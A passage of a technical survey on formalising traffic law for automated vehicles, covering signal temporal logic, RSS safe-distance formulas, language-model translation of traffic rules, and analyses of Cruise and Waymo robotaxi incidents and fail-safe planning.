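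Salem and colleagues use this case to criticise researchers who translate traffic law straight into formulas. A direct translation hides the decision about what "intends to cross" means in the definition of a term, so a safety engineer who later looks for the cause of a collision has no record of it. The criticism is fair, although someone who writes formulas could keep such a record too. The evidence is also slight, because they modelled only two scenarios, by hand, from a small part of one country's law. Their record made the faulty assumption easy to find once somebody had thought of the second scenario, but it would not have produced that scenario by itself.

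### Signal temporal logic

The zebra-crossing rules end in a manoeuvre, "stop". Engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL) to check whether a trajectory carries out the manoeuvre, and by what margin. STL is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions.

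The basic unit is a condition of the form $p \ge 0$. For "the speed is at most 0.1 m/s", $p$ is $0.1 - v$, which is positive when the car is slow enough and negative when it is too fast. The value of $p$ is the margin at that moment. STL then combines conditions and gives each combination a robustness, the signed margin by which the whole rule is satisfied or violated:

| Rule | Robustness |
|---|---|
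| Not A | The robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two |
| A or B | The larger of the two |
| Always A, written $\mathbf{G}A$ | The minimum over time |
| Eventually A, written $\mathbf{F}A$ | The maximum over time |

"Always" takes the minimum over time because one bad moment breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment satisfies it.

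The duty to stop at a stop sign is an "eventually" rule. At some moment while the car is in the stop zone, its speed must be at most 0.1 m/s:

$$r = \max_{t \,\in\, \text{stop zone}} \big(0.1 - v(t)\big)$$

Suppose the record contains four speeds from the zone:

| Speed (m/s) | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (m/s) | −3.9 | −1.7 | −0.8 | −2.4 |

The largest margin is −0.8, so the robustness is −0.8 and the car violated the rule. At its slowest, it was still moving 0.8 m/s too fast. If the engineer had written "always" by mistake, the robustness would have been −3.9. Even a car that stopped perfectly would fail that version of the rule, because it has to be moving when it enters and leaves the zone.

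The verdict depends on how often the system recorded the speed. If the readings were half a second apart, the car could hardly have stopped after the third one, because it would have had to brake to a standstill and then accelerate at about 7 m/s² to reach 2.5 m/s in time. If they were a second apart, about 3 m/s² would have been enough, and the checker might have missed a brief stop.

Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, robustness distinguishes a car that rolls through at walking pace from one that does not slow down at all. It is still crude, because a car that enters the zone at 15 m/s and one that enters at 5 m/s get the same score if their lowest speeds are equal. When a rule requires both a speed condition and a distance condition, the score is the smaller of the two values, and which one is smaller can depend on whether the engineer measured speed in metres per second or kilometres per hour.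 Researchers have proposed many alternatives, including averages over time. Halder and colleagues add one that combines the size of a violation in space with its extent in time.

Rule 171 also requires the driver to wait for a safe gap. STL has an operator for this, "A until B", which holds if B becomes true at some moment and A is true at every moment before it. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) paraphrases the rule as a duty to stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. That is clear enough to a person, but an engineer who translated it literally would make a mistake. At an empty junction the gap already exists when the car arrives, so there are no earlier moments to check, and the car satisfies "stopped until safe gap" without slowing down. The Highway Code requires it to stop there as well. The formula therefore needs a separate clause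 for the stop:

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{stopped}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big(\text{stopped} \Rightarrow (\text{stopped}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{safe gap})\big)$$

In words, the rule requires the car to stop at some point and, whenever it has stopped, to stay put until there is a gap. Even with this version, the checker wrongly reports a violation if the recording ends while the car is still waiting, because no gap has appeared.

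### The safe following distance

Traffic codes also require drivers to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, usually without giving a number that suits every case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of formal rules that Mobileye proposed, derives one from the physics of braking. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains the worst case behind it. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can during its response time, then brakes at only a minimum rate, and still must not hit the front car. The smallest distance that allows this is

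$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is its acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the rate at which it then brakes, and $b_f$ is the front car's hardest braking.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The terms are then:

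| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r\rho$ | The rear car covers this at its original speed before it responds | 10.0 m |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ | It covers this extra distance by accelerating | 0.25 m |
| $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$ | It needs this to brake from 21 m/s to a standstill | 55.1 m |
| $v_f^2/2b_f$ | The front car travels this far while braking, so it counts in the rear car's favour | −25.0 m |
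| Total | | 40.4 m |

At 20 m/s that is a gap of about two seconds. The total moves a good deal when a single assumption changes:

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 35.0 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |

An evaluator can write the rule in STL as "always, the actual gap minus $d_{\min}$ is at least zero". If the recorded gap was 30 metres, the margin is −10.4 metres under the original assumptions, which violates the rule, but +8 metres if the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s², which satisfies it.

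RSS users define the rear car's braking rate differently. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) defines it as the hardest comfortable braking, while *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) defines it as the least braking that the car is capable of. A car in good condition on a dry road can brake much harder than is comfortable, so the comfortable rate gives a longer following distance, though on ice it could give a shorter one.

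*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* also identifies a case in which the formula gives too short a distance. The formula is based on where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can reach the front car while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 6 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives 4.5 metres. After the response time, the rear car is doing 21 m/s and the front car 17 m/s. Two seconds later their speeds are equal and the rear car has gained 5 metres in total, so a gap of 4.5 metres would have closed before either car stopped. This case needs an additional formula.

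If another car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the ego vehicle violates the distance rule at once without having done anything. RSS therefore adds a proper response, which *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains in its formal verification of the model. Whenever the distance is too short, the following car must, within its response time, begin braking at its minimum rate or harder. The leading car may do anything except brake harder than the assumed maximum. An evaluator judging the ego vehicle after a cut-in should check for this response, since the gap alone mostly reflects what the other driver did.

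According to *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022), RSS aims to guarantee that a vehicle will not cause an accident, though it could still be involved in one. The guarantee also depends on assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead can brake. If that car can brake at 10 m/s², a gap of 40.4 metres is 5 metres too short.

### What gets lost

Words such as "reasonable" and "careful" are vague on purpose. Salem and colleagues point out that undefined terms keep the law flexible and let it develop, though they create some legal uncertainty, and that German legal scholars do not generally accept formalising the law. A court deciding whether a driver passed a crossing carefully can consider that the person on the pavement was a child with a ball, whereas a formula covers only the factors its author included. A single threshold will usually be too strict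 in some situations and too lax in others.

Vague rules also cause problems, because a developer cannot test a design against "careful" before a court has ruled, and two evaluators can watch the same drive and disagree. With a threshold, evaluators at least reach the same answer, and critics can challenge the threshold openly. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, see a role for legal experts in checking that formal rules capture the intent of the law and that the thresholds engineers add are legally defensible. That seems right, although an expert who approves 0.1 m/s as the threshold for "stop" will find it much harder to approve a number for "reasonable".

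Exceptions are another problem, because listing them all may be impossible. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules from German court decisions about the seemingly simple instruction "Do not cross a solid white line". Drivers may cross a solid line that marks the edge of the carriageway. Properly stored cargo may stick out over the line if this avoids endangering traffic on the right and does not endanger oncoming traffic. A driver may not cross the line to identify someone who has committed a harmless offence. One of the twenty rules allows crossing "only in exceptional cases", so encoding the whole list would still not produce a complete rule.

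Drivers also break some rules with general approval. Halder and colleagues give the example of a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane, which a car can't pass without leaving its lane. They consider it cumbersome and often impossible to write every such case into the rules in advance, so planners usually resolve conflicts between rules by priority while driving. A checker that reports a violation when the car goes round the obstacle is working correctly, but its report doesn't establish whether the car should have acted differently.

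An explicit exception for common violations would be easier to find and challenge than a looser threshold. If the engineer raises the limit for "stop" from 0.1 to 1 m/s, the car that slowed to 0.9 m/s passes with a margin of +0.1, and the designer's choice to permit rolling stops is contained in a setting that few people will ever look at.

Finally, some legal duties concern what the driver thinks. The Highway Code warns drivers not to assume that they can follow another vehicle that is overtaking. Harper and colleagues did not try to formalise such clauses, because nobody can measure compliance from outside unless the vehicle reports how it reached its decisions. Dal Pont and colleagues had similar trouble with the advice to watch out for cyclists at junctions, because it is unclear what this adds if a car's sensors constantly scan its entire surroundings.

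### Formalised traffic codes and language models

Despite these difficulties, researchers have formalised substantial pieces of traffic law. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) provided the first valid and consistent set of formal rules for any type of road. It covers dual carriageways and is based on the German traffic code. Manas and colleagues describe later work that put German motorway rules into temporal logic and then moved on to traffic lights and right of way at urban intersections. Another group used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify rules such as keeping a safe distance. Most projects still cover only part of a traffic code because encoding all of it is laborious. Jian and Yu (2026) add that formal rules also take a lot of work to maintain.

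Language models could do much of this work. An early system, TR2MTL, used GPT-4 to translate rules from the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into a temporal logic similar to STL. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL translated about 73% of the rules correctly.

Zin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on their twenty solid-line rules, with the logic programming language Prolog as the target. They tried three ways of giving it the task, and people checked the results:

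| What the model received | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| The rule in ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 |
| The rule in simplified, more logical English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 |
| The rule in ordinary English, with instructions to work through it in four stages | 15 of 20 |

In the four-stage version, the model identifies who may or may not do what and under which conditions, then describes the scene the rule assumes, such as two lanes with traffic in opposite directions. It then writes the logic and sets out the result. This seems to help, but a lead of three or four rules out of twenty is weak evidence, and the four-stage method failed on two rules that the lowest-scoring method got right. Some of the errors would matter on the road. Given ordinary English and examples, the model turned a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* left into one for traffic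 going straight ahead *and* left. All three methods failed on the rule that a driver must not even begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model also tended to turn time-dependent instructions, such as stopping until the light turns green, into permanent prohibitions, partly because Prolog has no built-in way to express time.

Dal Pont and colleagues had a smaller open model, Llama 3.3 70B, translate four Highway Code rules into a controlled form of English that software can run. Three reviewers judged three of the four translations faithful to the original, but only one fully correct. When the software reported syntax errors in two of the translations, the model correctly identified one error and fixed neither.

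A faithful translation of a traffic rule can still produce rules that conflict. Under one traffic-light rule, drivers must stop unless the light is green, but they may go on at amber if they are so close to the line that stopping might cause a collision. People who read the original understand the second part as an exception to the first. The model produced two separate rules, one requiring the car to stop if the light is not green and another allowing it to go on at amber if it is too close to stop. Because amber is not green, both rules apply to a car close to the line at amber, and neither takes precedence.

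Translation into STL is no easier. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to translate general engineering requirements, many of which involve converting units or working out durations. Human checkers found 53 of its formulas correct on 100 English examples, the same number as for the much larger Claude Opus 4.7. The commercial models often invented operators, got conversions wrong or mixed up which quantity a requirement referred to. On an older benchmark of simpler, grammar-generated sentences, a version of the small model that wrote its formulas directly matched the reference formula 81% of the time. The corresponding version matched it 42% of the time on the English part of the new benchmark.

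These error rates are too high for anyone to use the output without review, and a wrong formula can be hard to spot because it runs just as smoothly as a correct one. Newer models will probably confuse "and" with "or" less often, but someone will still have to choose thresholds. Where a rule called for something like a reasonable distance, GPT-4.1 often wrote a condition named "safe distance" without giving a number. A court or a regulator should set that number, even if a model could fill it in.

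## Judging behaviour that has already happened

The simplest thing to check against a finished rule is a drive that is already over, because the evaluator does not have to predict anything. What the evaluator needs is a trace, a series of snapshots of the road scene:

$$\sigma = (s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

Each snapshot $s_k$ contains the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and the road users around it at one time step, plus anything else the rules depend on, such as the state of a traffic light. The snapshots record the vehicle's behaviour but not its plans or sub-scores.

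### Outcome, conduct and pattern

An evaluator may want to know whether anyone came to harm (the outcome), whether the driving was proper (the conduct), or whether the same fault recurs across many trips (the pattern). One trace can be enough to judge the outcome and the conduct, but judging the pattern requires many traces.

The outcome of a drive often doesn't show whether the system drove properly. In autumn 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, drove past a stopped school bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to a letter from the school district's lawyer quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but the car broke the law. Conversely, if another driver runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the robotaxi has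 been in a crash but is not at fault.

Few crashes are easy to judge. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who was running across the street to her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

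On those figures the car reacted well, and from the moment the child appeared the crash may have been unavoidable. But it was unavoidable only at that speed. With steady braking, the distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, so the distance in which this car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

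The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has since released preliminary findings. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the child got out of the last of five cars queueing at a junction and crossed between it and the car in front. However well the Waymo braked, judging its conduct also requires deciding whether 17 mph was a proper speed for passing that queue near a school. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating how the Waymo was meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including its speed.

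### Fixed assertions

Harper and colleagues, whose translation of the UK Highway Code supplied the overtaking rule, also built software to run such rules on recorded drives. Harper and colleagues store the trace in a database that can calculate with map shapes, such as the outline of a lane. At each time step, the database evaluates the relevant assertions, which are logical statements about the driving, and returns a pass or a fail. They sort assertions by when the condition has to hold. Applied to a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, the four types might look like this:

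| Type | When the condition must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | At every time step | The car touches nobody |
| Pre-condition | Before a chosen moment | Before drawing level with the bus, the car has stopped |
| Execution condition | At that moment | As the car moves off, the stop arm is in |
| Post-condition | After that moment | Once stopped, the car stays put until the lights go off |

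An evaluator who wrote only the pre-condition would pass a car that stopped for the bus and then drove past the extended arm, as several robotaxis did.

Harper and colleagues argue that if an ADS satisfies every rule that the law expects of a human driver, its behaviour should be acceptable, or at least legal. The claim about legality is safer, because people also guard against other people's mistakes, as Myers and Saigol (2020) point out in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. For example, drivers usually avoid stopping on a bend with poor visibility, even though the driver behind is responsible for not hitting them. A car could pass every assertion without ever taking such precautions. Fixed assertions also fail a car that breaks a rule to avoid a crash, unless they include an exception for this.

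### Allowing for emergencies

Myers and Saigol designed a pass/fail scheme for simulated tests to deal with this second problem. If everyone else on the road behaves reasonably, the ADS must obey the traffic rules and avoid all collisions, and the whole system fails if it does not do so in every test. If someone else behaves unreasonably, a broken rule or a collision is graded by severity instead, for instance on a four-step scale from cosmetic damage to life-threatening injury. A reduced safety margin always counts as less severe than a collision, so a car receives only a small penalty for briefly following too closely to avoid hitting someone.

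One severity level is not yet a verdict. The evaluator runs many variations of the same kind of scenario and compares the resulting rate of harm with a limit that the regulator has set. In outline, the system passes if

$$e \sum_x p(x)\, h_i(x) \le \lambda_i$$

where $e$ is how often the scenario arises per hour of driving, $p(x)$ is the probability of variation $x$ when it does, $h_i(x)$ is 1 if that test ended in harm of severity $i$ or worse and 0 if it did not, and $\lambda_i$ is the limit. Suppose a pedestrian steps out between parked cars once in 100 hours of driving, and the variations that end in serious injury make up 2 in 10,000 of these events. The rate is then two serious injuries per million hours, which fails a limit of one.

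The scheme requires someone to decide what counts as reasonable behaviour by others. It is also of little use in investigating a real crash that began with another person's mistake, because the investigator has only one variation to examine and gets a severity level with nothing to add it to.

### Comparison with a careful driver

Evaluators can instead compare the ADS with a model of a competent and careful driver, the standard in the UN rules. The model specifies how long such a driver takes to notice a hazard and how hard they brake, and the evaluator works out what would have happened if that driver had been driving. Myers and Saigol argue that the regulator would in effect have to write and verify its own driving algorithm, and that developers might be forced to copy the algorithm's decisions if an ADS had to do at least as well in every scenario.

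*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) adds that tests of this kind can show that an autopilot outperforms people while overlooking cases where it fails and a person would have succeeded. The Santa Monica crash suggests a further gap, because a comparison that begins when the child appears assumes that the human is driving at the robotaxi's speed, although a careful driver might already have slowed down.

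### Four autopilots in simulation

Li and colleagues looked for failures without using a reference driver. They tested four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones that come with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. In each test, the ego vehicle had to follow a road, merge into traffic that had priority, or cross a junction. A critical test also involved an oncoming vehicle whose route might cross the ego vehicle's path and another vehicle just beyond the crossing point. A separate program, the oracle, examined the resulting trace for collisions, traffic violations and poor performance.

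The researchers chose starting positions and speeds at which going ahead was only just safe. They also made sure every test had at least one safe course of action, so nobody could excuse a collision as unavoidable.

The boundary is a good place to look for mistakes, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the ego vehicle is stationary and needs to travel 20 metres to clear a junction, while another car approaches at a steady 15 m/s. If the ego vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s², it takes 4.5 seconds to clear the junction, so the other car must be at least 67 metres away when it sets off. An autopilot that uses 3 m/s² instead calculates 3.7 seconds and sets off when the other car is as close as 55 metres. The mistake leads to a conflict only when the distance is between 55 and 67 metres. If testers picked distances at random up to 300 metres, about 4% of the tests would reveal it.

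All four autopilots had major defects, including accidents, software failures and traffic violations. Most of the accidents happened because the autopilot overestimated what the car could do when it switched from approaching carefully to crossing. Some autopilots also waited needlessly, which was safe but could cause congestion. These were open-source systems in 2024, so the results don't show how today's commercial robotaxis drive. The method also assumes that an autopilot that passes the hardest tests will pass the easier ones. This is plausible for a planner with explicit rules but may not hold for a learned one.

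### The San Francisco dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. The engineering consultancy Exponent carried out a root-cause analysis for the company, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged its timelines into one. The main events, in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her, were:

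| Time (s) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the next one | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in that lane hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
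| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops on top of her | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and drags her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi may have broken one constraint before any collision. California law requires drivers who approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed or take any other action necessary to protect them. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, so judging only the outcome would miss the possible violation. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with the law, though the words "any other action" leave some room for argument.

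It is also disputed whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent allowed a human driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, together more than the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan hit her. A computer can react faster, and by Exponent's own calculation, a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a system that waited for her to land had no time to process what had happened, while one that responded to the Nissan's collision had about 2.1 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to that collision.

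Koopman objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison from one event to the next, which can excuse nearly any behaviour. Exponent judges the robotaxi as a machine when it accelerates towards a pedestrian, and says its predictions justified accelerating. But when the robotaxi fails to brake in time, Exponent compares it with a human driver and says the human could not have reacted in time either.

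The robotaxi's behaviour after the impact is much easier to judge. The constraint was that a car that has hit somebody must not drive on until it has found out where they are, and even Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have stayed and investigated. The system wrongly registered a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but the software did not recognise this because of a map error. On this account, correcting either mistake would have kept the car where it was. It stopped after 20 feet only because the software detected a mismatch in the wheels' rotation. Otherwise it might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet.

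Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault. The car did what its designers programmed it to do with the information it had, so the recording alone cannot show why they allowed a car to move 0.05 seconds after stopping for a collision, before a remote worker could look at the scene. Koopman conjectures that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. Exponent's remit excluded Cruise's wider safety systems and culture, and the published analysis is heavily redacted.

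The case also shows that where a recording ends can affect how behaviour is judged. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. A viewer would have seen a hit-and-run driver throw a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi and had no reason to ask about the dragging, which was the worst thing the robotaxi did.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. From autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to remain stopped. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its far side while students were getting off. The agency had evidence of one incident, but Waymo's cars were covering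 about two million miles a week, so it reasoned that there had probably been others.

Blad reports that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented nine. AJC (2025) obtained video of six of the Atlanta incidents, which shows cars crossing a double yellow line to get round a bus at least three times, and otherwise slowing or briefly stopping before carrying on.

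Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that stop the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the system predicted other road users' actions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions.

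That account fits the cars that stopped and then moved off, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

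On video, this looks just like the fault Waymo had described in the recall, in which a car stops for the bus and then drives on. Only the messages between the car and the remote worker point to a different cause. They also raise questions, such as why the software needed the worker's help and why one mistaken answer was enough to make the car go. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

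Five human drivers passed the same bus while it was stopped. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, so it did rather well compared with the traffic around it, but all six vehicles failed by the standard of a careful driver or the law.

CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo's safety chief said in January the company was confident its cars outperformed people around school buses, and mentioned more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. Nobody can check that claim without knowing how often each group meets a stopped bus. If there were 1,000 human encounters for every robotaxi encounter, robotaxis that drove like people would commit about 10 violations a year, and Waymo's two dozen in half a school year would be a poor result. If there were only 100 human encounters for every robotaxi encounter,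 they would commit about 100, and Waymo would be doing better than people.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

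### What a clean record covers

Eight months without a citation is good news, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires that someone saw the violation.

The record also comes from particular versions of the software. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, shortly before the release that the company blames for the school-bus fault. Those miles could not have revealed a fault that did not yet exist, and any later release could introduce another.

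Even a large number of encounters without a violation may include very few difficult ones. Suppose a fleet encounters 10,000 stopped school buses without a violation. If every encounter were alike, an evaluator could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. But if the car approached from a side street, as in Atlanta, in only five of those encounters, the evaluator could be 95% confident only that the failure rate for such approaches was below about 45%.

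## Future configurations and how they are predicted

A trace contains only the course of events that took place. A planner deciding what to do next has to compare several that have not happened yet, and so does anyone who checks its decision. Each of them is a sequence of future configurations, where a configuration is a possible arrangement of the scene at one later moment:

$$c_t = (x_t, v_t, m_t;\; y_t^{1}, w_t^{1}, \dots, y_t^{n}, w_t^{n})$$

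Here $x_t$ and $v_t$ are the ego vehicle's position and speed at time $t$, and $y_t^{i}$ and $w_t^{i}$ are those of the $i$-th other road user. The term $m_t$ is the ego vehicle's operating mode, such as normal driving, driving with a known defect or coming to a safe stop.

The mode belongs in the definition because it limits what can happen next. Two cars may have the same position and speed, but if one has weak brakes, only the other may be able to stop for a pedestrian. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) likewise treats an automated vehicle's models of its own shape, motion and capabilities as part of the scene.

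### Three ways to predict other road users

The planner chooses the ego vehicle's part of each configuration but has to predict other road users' parts. It can make these predictions in three main ways, and "safe" means something different in each.

The simplest method predicts only the most likely path for each road user, often by assuming that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. A plan counts as safe if it stays clear of those paths, but this judgement is reliable only if the forecast is right.

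The planner can also use a probability distribution over forecasts. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to generate several possible futures for the surrounding traffic, each with a weight, and estimates the chance of a collision from them. A plan counts as safe if that chance stays below a chosen limit. Such estimates can miss rare behaviour. If 1 pedestrian in 100 would step out, ten random samples will include no such pedestrian about 90% of the time. The method also keeps only the most likely continuations at each step to save computing time, which excludes the most unusual behaviour.

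The third option is a reachable set, which contains every place that another road user could get to by a given time. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020), the set for another car comes from applying the largest and smallest control inputs that the model allows, within the traffic rules. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) requires, among other things, that

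$$Y_0(t) \cap Y_i(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{for every other vehicle } i$$

where $Y_0(t)$ is the area that the ego vehicle could occupy at time $t$ and $Y_i(t)$ is the area that vehicle $i$ could occupy. A "safe" verdict then covers every behaviour in the set, however unlikely. It covers nothing outside the set, such as a driver who runs a red light when the model assumes that drivers obey signals.

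### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 25 metres ahead. The system needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², so its stopping distance is

$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 15 \text{ m}$$

The car can therefore travel another 10 metres, for one second, and still be guaranteed to stop before it reaches the pedestrian. After that, it must slow down to keep this guarantee.

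| Prediction | Assumption about the pedestrian | Is it safe to hold 10 m/s? |
|---|---|---|
| One forecast | Will stay at the kerb | Yes, all the way past |
| Distribution | Has a 1% chance of stepping out too late for the car to stop | Yes, if the limit is above 1% |
| Reachable set | May step out at any moment | Yes, but only for the next 10 m |

The single forecast is right 99% of the time in this example, but if a car relied on it to pass 50 such pedestrians a day, one of them would step out too late every two days on average.

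Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* that a system gives up the option of braking when it wrongly decides to pass a pedestrian, but the error becomes apparent only if the pedestrian enters the road.

The guarantee has a cost too. If the pedestrian stays at the kerb but might step out at any moment, the highest speed from which the car can still stop falls as it gets closer:

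| Distance to the pedestrian | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.8 m/s |
| 5 m | 5 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.6 m/s |

On these terms, the car would creep up to the pedestrian and never get past. Letting it through requires assuming a top speed for the pedestrian, as in the earlier example of the parked vehicles. Suppose the pedestrian is 3 metres from the car's path and walks at no more than 1.5 m/s, and so needs at least two seconds to reach it. A car 4.5 metres long that is 5 metres away and travelling at 5 m/s will be clear in 1.9 seconds, so it can go, although the guarantee again does not cover a pedestrian who runs.

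*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a zebra crossing where the conventional reachable set for one pedestrian is so large that it holds up two automated cars. The paper proposes using recorded movements to compute a smaller set for the pedestrian's current mode of behaviour. This lets cars through more often, but a pedestrian who suddenly changes mode may leave the set.

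Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren argue in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* that formal methods can make an ADS perform worse than it needs to if they rely on worst-case assumptions, and can make it unsafe if they assume that other people follow the rules.

### Plans that always keep a safe stop

A planner can use more than one kind of prediction. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* combines a probabilistic plan for ordinary driving with a fail-safe plan based on reachable sets.

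*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains how such a fallback can remain available throughout a drive. Each plan has a short intended part followed by a fail-safe part that ends in a safe state. The car drives the intended part only if the whole plan passes verification. Otherwise, the planner adjusts the intended part and tries again. If no plan passes, the car carries out the fail-safe part of the previous plan, which has already passed verification.

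At the kerb, if the planner worked in steps of a tenth of a second, each plan to hold speed would need one metre for the intended movement and 15 metres for the stop. The first ten would pass. The eleventh would need 16 metres when only 15 were left, so the car would have to slow down.

Gentler fail-safe braking would be more comfortable if the car ever had to use it, but it would make ordinary driving more cautious. At 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 metres, so the car would have to start slowing as soon as it detected the pedestrian. A full stop is also not always a safe state. A car halfway over a railway crossing, for instance, needs a fallback that gets it off the tracks.

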